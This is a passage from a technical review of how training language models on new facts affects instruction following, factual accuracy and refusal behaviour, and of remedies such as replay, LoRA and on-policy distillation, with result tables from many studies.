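Direct training lowered the instruct model's score by more than a third, while the alternative did not lower it. The slight rise above 35.3% is within sampling error for about 500 prompts. The starting scores are oddly low, though. On the instruction-level measure, Jindal and colleagues' Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 47.8%, while Kou and colleagues' much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 77.1%. Jindal and colleagues' test setup probably captured only part of their model's ability.

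GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems given with five worked examples in the prompt, shows a loss that did not appear in the IFEval scores. The original instruct model scored 75.1% when any correct final number counted and 75.0% when the answer also had to be in the expected format. After the base model was trained on 1 billion news tokens and the weight difference was added, these scores were 73.2% and 49.5%. The model could still do the mathematics but often did not follow the format. Training the instruct model directly gave a higher strict score of 55.4%.

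Some of this damage occurred in the base model. Its strict GSM8K score fell from 49.2% to 39.0% during the news training, while its lenient score fell by less than three points. So even a base model can lose useful behaviour, such as copying a format from examples.

Jindal and colleagues conclude that developers should update the base model first and then give it instruction-following ability. Their IFEval results support updating the base model first. But they didn't ask the models questions about the news articles, so the scores don't show which model learned more from them. They also didn't compare using the weight difference with ordinary instruction tuning after the news training. Bhushan and colleagues use similar reasoning when they train new knowledge into a base model and then transfer it to an instruct model by weight arithmetic.

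### Comparisons without general instruction tuning

Kou and colleagues trained base models on documents and then on QA pairs. The resulting models scored at most 32% on IFEval, but they had no general instruction tuning, and the new training didn't teach them to obey a word limit or write in a requested format. Their low scores therefore don't show that adding facts first ruins instruction following.

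Scores in this range are close to those of base models. Jindal and colleagues found that four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, without further training, scored between 14.6% and 25.7% on the same instruction-level measure. The comparison is rough because the models and test setups differ, but it is more consistent with the models never having learned to follow instructions than with the documents having destroyed that ability.

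Jindal and colleagues also tested DocChat, a version of the Llama 3 8B base model tuned to answer questions about documents, and the result helps to separate these explanations. DocChat scored 34.7% on instruction-level IFEval. When they added the weight changes from Llama 3's own instruction tuning, the score rose to 46.0%, close to the 47.8% of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The narrow training had left the model weak at following general instructions but still able to gain that ability. DocChat learned a skill rather than a new document collection, so the same test on Kou and colleagues' models would give more direct evidence.

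Kou and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't isolate the effect of their own document training because the starting points differ. It also can't isolate the effect of order. A fair comparison would start from one base model and use the same documents and general instruction data in both orders, with equal numbers of passes. It would also include a model given only the instruction tuning, to show how much instruction following that data can teach. Researchers would then measure domain accuracy and IFEval scores. The table shows which of these parts each study included.

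| Study | General instruction tuning after the new text | New text after general instruction tuning | Questions about the new text | Test of instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | No, only short QA pairs | No | Yes | No |
| Jindal and colleagues | Only by adding a weight difference | Yes | No | IFEval |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, including summaries | AlpacaEval |
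| Öncel and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, on news events | No |
| Kou and colleagues | No, only domain QA | Yes | Yes | IFEval |

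## Adding facts after instruction tuning

When a developer trains an instruction-tuned model on new facts, the training text strongly affects how much of its instruction-following ability the model loses. In published experiments, the loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the model's IFEval score.

### Raw text and the chat template

Instruct models read conversations in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Instruction tuning teaches the model to act as an assistant after those markers. Raw documents don't contain the markers, so continued pretraining on raw text only teaches the model to continue documents. Jindal and colleagues' instruct model lost more than a third of its IFEval score after this kind of training. *Knowledge-Instruct* describes raw-text training as breaking the template and leaving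 the model very poor at conversation, so the researchers instruction-tuned those models again.

A developer can instead put the new text inside the template. *IKnow* does this by turning the text into exercises with a request and a reply. Grammar-parsing software prepares them, so the method needs no generator. Take the Tellwick sentence "It accepts unopened pumps for 45 days after delivery." The exercises could

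- hide one token and ask the model to supply it
- hide a whole phrase, such as "for 45 days after delivery"
- ask for the sentence's subject, verb and object, or give those and ask for the sentence.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on two collections: the 3,000 news articles in RepliQA and 50 scientific papers from SciQAG. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The table shows the results of updating all the weights.

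| Training | Llama, RepliQA | Llama, SciQAG | Qwen, RepliQA | Qwen, SciQAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 39.5 | 28.7 | 37.5 |
| Raw text | 0.2 | 39.4 | 28.8 | 37.1 |
| Hidden tokens | 35.5 | 39.7 | 31.7 | 38.6 |
| Hidden phrases | 35.6 | 40.1 | 30.4 | 37.9 |
| Subject, verb and object | 36.8 | 40.0 | 29.4 | 38.3 |

Training on raw text made Llama's answers about RepliQA collapse but barely changed the other three scores, so raw text doesn't always cause a collapse. Counting further runs with LoRA, the exercises beat raw text in 19 of 24 comparisons. All five exceptions came from Llama with LoRA, where raw text scored a respectable 37.2 on RepliQA.

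The best score was only 3.9 points above the original model's, and the researchers ran each experiment once. The exercises probably teach few facts, because hiding one token trains the model on that token alone, and a sentence that begins with "It" never names Tellwick Pumps. The researchers also didn't test instruction following with IFEval or a similar benchmark. The trained models could still answer questions, but this is weaker evidence that they still followed instructions than such a test would provide.

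### QA data

Training on QA pairs causes some of the largest losses in general abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three instruct models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 9,600 pairs from energy and engineering documents and, in separate runs, on 9,600 pairs from biomedical articles published after the models' release. Each run was a single pass through the data. Domain accuracy rose by 15 points on average, and the table shows the effect on general abilities.

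| Test | Average change in points | Median words per answer, before | Median words per answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BBH (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | −0.4 | – | – |

SmolLM3-3B fared worst. It gained 21 points on the biomedical questions while its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%.

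Shi and colleagues scored MMLU differently from the other tests, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. The MMLU score fell only slightly, which supports the suspicion that Kou and colleagues' models, whose written answers scored below chance, had mostly lost the ability to answer in the required format rather than the knowledge.

### Fact data and the mild losses in Knowledge-Instruct

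*Knowledge-Instruct* reports much smaller losses for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained it on fact statements from the MultiHop-RAG news articles, together with general instruction examples, then ran nine general tests. The table shows five of the scores and the average of all nine.

| Test | Original Llama | General instruction data only | Facts with general data | Raw documents, then general data |
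|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.2 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| TriviaQA | 70.1 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 65.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.6 | 38.2 | 35.3 | 22.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.3 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 56.3 |
| Average of nine | 61.0 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 60.4 |

The average score rose after fact training, but little of the gain came from the facts. Training only on OpenOrca, an open set of general instructions, raised the average almost as much. It also accounted for all of the small drop on GSM8K. The clearest harm from adding facts was on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell two points more than with OpenOrca alone.

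None of the nine tests measures instruction following directly. They cover knowledge, reasoning and reading, and the testing software the researchers used normally scores six of them by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answer options. After Shi and colleagues' training, scores on a test of that kind barely changed, while IFEval scores fell sharply. A model that no longer follows instructions could therefore still score well on most of the nine tests.

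Llama probably hadn't deteriorated that far. It still wrote out solutions to GSM8K's mathematics problems, and when the prompt included the relevant articles, its accuracy on MultiHop-RAG questions rose from 70.7% to 80.0%. Mixing in general data is the most likely reason. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), training the same Llama model only on synthetic data for 542 new facts weakened its instruction following, while adding general data from Tulu 3 raised it above the original model's level.

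Gentler training is a less likely explanation, since *Knowledge-Instruct* used the same learning rate as Shi and colleagues, 0.00001. Llama's size may have helped, since it has at least twice as many parameters as the models in the QA experiments.

### Short answers and drift

Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the length and style of the new answers. These averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. A model trained only on the short answers starts to answer everything briefly. In one IFEval example, the prompt was to write a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words in lowercase, while the trained model wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

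Across 60 models trained in various ways, those whose answers shrank most also tended to lose most on IFEval (rank correlation 0.77). But shorter answers can't explain the whole drop. Compliance with length instructions fell by only 11 points, perhaps because a short answer still satisfies an upper limit. It fell by 55 points or more for instructions about format, required openings and endings, or several constraints at once. Answers much longer than the original model's also failed often. The change in length seems to be the most visible sign of a broader change in how the model responds.

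Nothing in ordinary fact training prevents such a change, because the loss covers only the new answers. Shi and colleagues tested this by penalising the model for departing from its original predictions in different places. At a given point in a text $h$, the penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_v p_0(v\mid h)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v\mid h)}{p_\theta(v\mid h)},$$

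where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities from the original model and the model in training. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they move apart.

Applying the penalty to the new domain answers hardly helped, and IFEval still fell by 43 points. Applying it to text that the model had written without a chat template reduced the fall to 14 points, and applying it to the model's own answers to general instructions reduced it to about 3. The models kept their behaviour best when the penalty covered the situations in which they normally use it. This is strong evidence that the models drifted on prompts unlike the new data, because the researchers changed only where the penalty applied.

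### Capacity and oversized updates

A model might also lose behaviour because it has run out of capacity to store information. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a transformer stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and then trained it on Spanish text. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty on changes to its earlier predictions. The same kind of model pretrained on just 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish with little loss, so it still had spare capacity.

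Developers train modern small models on thousands of tokens per parameter, so this limit could matter in practice. But a small document collection adds very little information relative to a model's capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model can store 6 billion bits. Shi and colleagues' 9,600 answers contain roughly 288,000 tokens. Even at 17 bits per token, about the most needed to specify one token from a vocabulary of 128,000, the answers contain about 5 million bits, less than 0.1% of that capacity.

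The penalty experiment is better evidence than this estimate. With the penalty on general answers, the models learned as many new facts as before and kept nearly all their instruction following. If storing the new facts had required the space that held the old behaviour, protecting that behaviour should have lowered domain accuracy.

Training can also change the weights more than the new facts require. Marek and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in their 6-million-parameter models, although training took proportionally more steps and the benefit shrank at very low rates. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* tested the idea on larger models by undoing some of the changes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,920 questions whose answers it could not recall, then reset the weights that had changed most to their original values.

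| Share of weights reset | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0 |
| 5% | 49.9 |
| 20% | 54.8 |
| 40% | 55.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 |

Resetting 20% of the weights undid more than 90% of the total change and raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Accuracy on the training questions also improved, so many of the updates weren't helping the model fit its data. But the share of weights that could be reset without lowering accuracy varied widely. After training on 1,920 questions from another group, resetting 40% of the weights cut accuracy from 57.7% to 6.9%. The experiment tested factual recall in a base model, so it is only evidence by analogy for the claim that oversized updates damage instruction following.

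Tests of knowledge can easily miss a loss of instruction following. Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and almost eliminated forgetting with a penalty on text the model had written without a chat template. They measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. Shi and colleagues used text sampled in the same way, but their models still lost 14 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The two training procedures also differed, so the choice of test may not be the only reason for the different results.

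The best-supported explanation for the loss of instruction following is that the model drifts towards the short, direct style of the new answers. High learning rates probably make this drift worse. Lack of capacity is the weakest explanation for collections of this size, though it might matter for a very small model or millions of facts.

### False answers on other subjects

Training a model on unfamiliar facts may also make it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, which IFEval doesn't measure. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) provided the first controlled evidence of this. The experiments used a base model, PaLM 2-S, and questions about simple facts from Wikidata, such as where a town is.

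To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked each question with ten sets of examples in the prompt. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They labelled a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the trained models on other questions.

The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the models had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. It then fell as they learned the rest. A simple formula fitted the results well:

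$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the examples are unknown, the formula gives 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all.

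The damage was worst when every training fact was unknown to the model. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping early or removing the unknown examples. Both suit a developer who wants to teach a model a task, but they don't help with knowledge injection, where the purpose is to learn the unknown facts.

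Training on unknown facts can lower a model's accuracy even after a single pass through the data. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, every model trained for one epoch. Llama-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower after training on 1,920 unknown facts than after training on 240. On questions about the facts it had originally known best, it scored 83.5% after training on unknown facts and 93.2% after training on familiar ones.

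### Overwriting neighbours or learning to guess

These false answers may arise because new facts disturb old ones that the model stores in a similar way, or because the training teaches the model to answer whether it knows or not. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations. They first repeated the earlier experiment, mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts that the model had known well peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy didn't fall when they trained the model only on known facts.

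They then trained the model on up to a million invented facts, each assigning a made-up place to a real country. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by at most 4 points with random identifiers, however many facts the model learned. This suggests that the loss didn't come from a shortage of capacity, which should have caused similar damage in both cases.

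Names between the two extremes caused intermediate damage. The table shows the results with 10,000 facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity, before training, between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities. A value of 1 would mean the representations point in the same direction.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
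|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject to an answer. Let $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ be the representations of a new place and a familiar one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the model's score for Greece as the country of the familiar place by an amount proportional to

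$$\eta\,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the angle brackets measure how far the two representations overlap. Bergadena overlaps with Milan, so the model moves slightly towards placing Milan in Greece. One such push is harmless, but thousands can change the answer, especially if the model was only just confident in Italy.

Forgetting seems to depend on the direction of the change in the weights as well as its size. When the researchers penalised the distance between the new weights and earlier ones, the model forgot about as much as before. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting only by preventing the model from learning the new facts. Company documents are full of ordinary names like Ruth Dalgleish and Leith, so developers can take little reassurance from the near-immunity to forgetting seen with random identifiers.

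These results don't rule out learning to guess, because a model could learn to guess about strange identifiers while answering as usual about real cities. Kaplan and colleagues also tested only facts the model had known, but guessing matters most for facts it has never known.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied that case while instruction-tuning the base model Qwen3-4B. They split the answers in a set of human-written conversations into separate claims. For each claim, they wrote five questions and sampled two answers per question from the base model to see whether it could recall the claim consistently. They then trained three models on the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals each, and varied only which factual claims the answers kept. They asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people.

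| Share of known claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Claims that were correct | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

FActScore is the average share of correct claims per biography, with a refusal counted as fully correct. The first two models are 31 points apart on this measure. When refusals are excluded, the model trained on known claims scores about 47 and the model trained on an even mixture about 37, so the rest of the gap comes from refusals. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers contained only known claims learned to refuse often.

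This fits the guessing account well. An even mixture of known and unknown claims was also as harmful as unknown claims alone, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' formula would put the harm about halfway between that of only known and only unknown claims. The measures differ, and the answers with only known claims contained more claims on average, so exactly how harm changes with the share of unknown claims is uncertain.

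However, the model trained only on known claims gave far fewer correct facts in total. In a related comparison, a model trained on answers with the unknown claims removed scored 3.2 points lower on IFEval than one trained on the original answers, because it refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. The new facts are also unknown to the model by definition, so a developer can't filter them out. A developer could still use the method to choose the general instruction data to mix with them, so that the new documents are the only source of unfamiliar claims.

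A finished instruct model may be more cautious than earlier versions, so it could lose more of that caution when trained on new facts. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of its instruction tuning. Refusals on the biography test rose from 9 after supervised fine-tuning to 200 after preference tuning and 229 after reinforcement learning. QA data that gives a confident answer to every question could make the model refuse less often, though none of these experiments tested this.

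Updating a fact can leave the model inconsistent. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models from four families on invented facts, then on sentences that stated new answers without denying the old ones. The models gave the new answers to open questions, but accepted both versions as true when asked to check statements. If Tellwick Pumps cut its returns period from 45 days to 30, a model trained on the new notice might correctly say 30 days and still agree with a customer who insisted on 45.

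## Protecting or restoring behaviour with replay and distillation

A developer who trains new facts into a finished instruct model can add examples of its old behaviour to the training data, limit how the weights change, or repair the model afterwards by training it to match the version from before the new training. Some newer methods change how the model learns the facts, so that learning them disrupts fewer of its existing abilities.

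### Replay

Replay means mixing general or earlier-style examples into the new training data. If a share $\alpha$ of the training consists of general examples, the model minimises

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{general}},$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on text about the new facts and $L_{\text{general}}$ is the loss on the general examples. An update that makes the model answer every request in eight words now raises the second term, so training pushes back against it. The cost is that general examples take up training that could have gone to the new documents.

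SYNAPSE, the training method in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, uses a large share of replay. The researchers invented events for 2030 to 2035, such as elections and typhoons, and had GPT-4.1 write news articles about them. They trained instruct models on the articles, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer usually contains reasoning that leads to the new fact, while the worse one is outdated, made up or a needless refusal. If the data doesn't answer the question, the better answer is a refusal. Half of the pairs, about 28,000 for 542 new facts, were general-purpose pairs from Tulu 3.

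The three trained models answered 65% to 79% of the questions about the events. The table shows what happened to their other behaviour, with scores in percent. IFBench is a harder test of the same kind as IFEval, and the last test has 258 unanswerable questions that a model should decline to answer.

| Model | Test | Original | Event data only | With Tulu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 74.2 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
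| | IFBench | 22.8 | 14.0 | 24.8 |
| | Unanswerable | 81.0 | 69.0 | 83.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | IFEval | 82.6 | 76.9 | 81.7 |
| | IFBench | 30.3 | 24.5 | 27.9 |
| | Unanswerable | 77.1 | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | IFEval | 78.6 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| | IFBench | 22.1 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
| | Unanswerable | 66.7 | 72.5 | 74.8 |

Llama's IFEval score rose even without general data, while its IFBench score fell by almost nine points, so a developer who ran only IFEval would have missed the decline. Adding Tulu 3 data recovered most of the losses. The clearest exception is Olmo, which remained 11 points worse at declining unanswerable questions, even though 40% of the event pairs taught it to decline. The comparison doesn't include accuracy on the new facts, so it doesn't show whether the general data reduced how well the models learned them.

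### LoRA

LoRA limits the form of the update. For each weight matrix $W$ that the developer chooses to adapt, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 numbers. This reduces the memory and compute needed for training, and it rules out most possible changes to $W$. But $BA$ acts on every prompt, so a small adapter can still change the model's behaviour on prompts that have nothing to do with the new facts.

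Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested how many facts an adapter can hold before the model's other answers get worse. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1 and 3,000 facts that it didn't know, using one question-answer pair per fact. The table gives scores in percent. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions.

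| New facts | New facts recalled | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.7 | 55.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 68.2 | 53.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 61.5 | 48.1 |
| 100 | 98 | 66.3 | 47.4 |
| 500 | 100 | 64.9 | 44.7 |
| 3,000 | 98 | 57.9 | 46.1 |

The adapter never reached its capacity, but training on only ten facts still made other answers worse, and it lowered MMLU scores more than training on 500 did. With so little data, the model overused a few answers. Across roughly 210,000 answers to questions about people, places and organisations, it named the French town of Alençon 9,393 times.

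The model also stopped responding that it didn't know the answer. Before training, it declined to answer 3,189 questions, about 15% of the total. After learning one fact it declined 758, and after learning ten it declined none. This is direct evidence that training an instruct model on confident question-and-answer data makes it less likely to decline to answer.

Pletenev and colleagues replayed facts that Llama already knew. With 3,000 new facts, adding one known fact for each new one raised MMLU from 57.9% to 62.3% and lowered recall from 98% to 92%. Adding ten known facts for each new one cut recall to 48% and MMLU to 55.4%. The known facts didn't bring back refusals either. Like the new facts, they were short, confident answers, with no examples of declining a question. Replay seems to protect mainly the behaviour in the replayed examples, which is a reason to prefer varied chat data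 like Tulu 3.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines combined replay with a later repair stage. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions, so it started from the instruct model Qwen3-8B. It used real documents and synthetic chat data. The data that Qwen's developers had used was not available, so the researchers had Qwen3-8B answer prompts from Tulu 3. These answers preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

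| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same model after distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Replaying chat data during training prevented 34 of the 40 points of loss on IFEval, but lowered the score on the company questions by seven points. When the researchers varied the proportions, models trained on a larger share of documents learned more, and those trained on at least 30% chat data kept most of their instruction following, though no mixture preserved all of it. Models trained with LoRA learned less about the company and still lost instruction following.

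Even training on chat data alone lowered IFEval scores. In a further test, Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on its own answers to Tulu 3 prompts. This data contained nothing the model didn't already do, yet the model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate.

This is surprising, because on average such training shouldn't change the model at all. If the answers $y$ to a question $q$ come from the model's own probabilities $p_\theta$, the average gradient is

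$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[-\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y\mid q)\right] = -\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid q) = 0,$$

since the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one. But a training batch contains only a small sample of those answers. Some turn up more often than they should, so the gradient isn't exactly zero and the weights move slightly. The stored answers then come from a model that no longer exists, and later batches can pull the weights further away. Thinking Machines offers this as a possible explanation, and doesn't test it separately.

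### On-policy distillation, step by step

The final stage of the experiment used on-policy distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher model. On-policy means that the student writes the text it is trained on. Here the student was the model trained on documents and chat data, and the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B.

1. The student receives a prompt from Tulu 3 and writes an answer.
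2. The teacher processes the same prompt and answer, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student wrote.
3. The developer subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's for every token. The result is that token's penalty.
4. Training makes tokens with high penalties less likely and tokens with negative penalties more likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

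At a given point in a text $h$, the average penalty over the tokens $v$ that the student might write is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_T)=\sum_v p_\theta(v\mid h)\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(v\mid h)}{p_T(v\mid h)},$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The forward divergence swaps the two models, so it weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's.

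Suppose a user asks for a letter in lowercase, and the only plausible first tokens are "dear", which begins a letter, and "You", which begins a curt sentence. Because it was trained on short answers, the student gives "You" a higher probability than "dear".

| First token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| dear | 0.2 | 0.9 | $\ln(0.2/0.9) = -1.50$ |
| You | 0.8 | 0.1 | $\ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08$ |

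The divergence is $0.2 \times (-1.50) + 0.8 \times 2.08 = 1.36$. If training raises the student's probability of "dear" to 0.6, the divergence falls to 0.31, and at 0.9 it reaches zero. Every token's penalty is then zero, so even a small batch leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning on stored answers never reaches a point where every batch does this.

The method can correct only what the student writes. If the student never produces the name "Ruth Dalgleish" when asked who signs Tellwick's refunds, the method has no token to reward. Thinking Machines therefore taught the company's facts with ordinary training first and used distillation only to restore behaviour.

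### How much distillation restores

Distillation raised IFEval from 79% to 83%, and sampling error could explain the remaining gap to the original 85%. Accuracy on company questions also rose, from 36% to 41%, although the distillation prompts were unrelated to the company. The model can't have learned new company facts from them, so it probably became better at retrieving or expressing facts it had already learned.

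Thinking Machines reports distillation only for the model that had already trained with replay. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested distillation on models that had lost much more of their instruction-following ability in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills, then used general prompts to distil it from the original model, which scored 74.3% on IFEval.

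| New skill | IFEval after fine-tuning | IFEval after distillation | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering chemistry questions | 35.3 | 52.9 | 45% |
| Using software tools | 49.8 | 59.1 | 38% |
| Medical reasoning | 56.6 | 67.6 | 62% |

Accuracy on the new skills changed by no more than 0.2 points during the repair, so distillation didn't erase what the models had just learned. But it left them 7 to 21 points short on IFEval. In the Thinking Machines experiment, distillation recovered four of the six missing points, or 67%, a similar share to the other experiment's. Replay contributed a lot to the near-complete recovery there because it had left little to repair. More distillation might have closed the gap in the other experiment.

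### Choosing the teacher

A student that trains on its own text can still forget if it has the wrong teacher. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained base models on mathematics with different teachers and measured forgetting on seven general tests, including IFEval. The table shows the changes for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points.

| Teacher | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
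| A copy of the student trained by reinforcement learning | +6.2 | −0.2 |
| A copy of the student trained by supervised fine-tuning | +2.2 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model | −1.9 | −2.7 |

Qwen3-8B was better than the student at both mathematics and the general tests, yet the student got worse at both with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. Xu and colleagues suggest that a different model's predictions differ from the student's on far more than mathematics, and that the student picks up those differences too. To check this, they divided the change in the student's predictions on the general tests by the change on mathematics. The ratio was 1.65 with Qwen3-8B as teacher and 0.11 with the copy trained by reinforcement learning. Their experiments didn't involve new facts, but the results are consistent with Thinking Machines' choice of an earlier version of the student as the teacher.

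Researchers disagree about which direction of divergence is better. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), switching from reverse to forward divergence lowered the IFEval score below the original model's at both model sizes tested. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward divergence worked best in their experiments, where the student had to learn something new.

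The gradients may explain this. A model turns a raw score for each token into a probability, and under the forward divergence the gradient for a token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Ruth" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it almost none, the gradient is about −0.9, which pushes the student strongly towards the name. Under the reverse divergence, the gradient is multiplied by the student's tiny probability and nearly disappears. The reverse divergence may therefore suit repair and the forward divergence new facts, though no one has compared them on both.

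### Self-distillation with the document in the prompt

Shenfeld and colleagues' own method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), uses distillation to teach the facts themselves, aiming to avoid damage instead of repairing it. A 2024 method by Zhaorui Yang and colleagues has the same name, but it trains the model offline, on a fixed set of answers the model wrote beforehand. In Shenfeld and colleagues' 2026 method, the student writes new answers throughout training.

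The 2026 method uses one model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only a question, while the teacher's also includes the source article and a worked answer. When the student starts to answer a question about Tellwick's refunds, the teacher has the notice in its prompt and gives "Ruth" a high probability where the name belongs. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so it can learn the name without having written it. Because the teacher is nearly the same model, its answers keep the student's usual length and style.

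The researchers tested this on roughly 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, with questions written by GPT-5. The table gives closed-book accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, except in the last row. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the new facts but don't name the events.

| Training | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
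|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on QA pairs | 80 | 80 |
| 2026 SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

When the teacher's prompt contained only the article, without the worked answer, accuracy was 75%, below ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison somewhat favours SDFT, because the researchers tried up to four passes through the data for SDFT and at most two for fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning rarely improved after the first pass, but other studies have found that facts need many exposures.

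The SDFT paper measured forgetting only in its experiments on skills. With SDFT, IFEval was 66.8% after training on chemistry, 71.9% after tool use and 72.3% after medicine, compared with 35.3%, 49.8% and 56.6% after fine-tuning. IFEval still fell by 7.5 points after chemistry, a drop obscured by the average over six general tests, which fell by only one point. Training on facts might cause more or less forgetting than training on skills.

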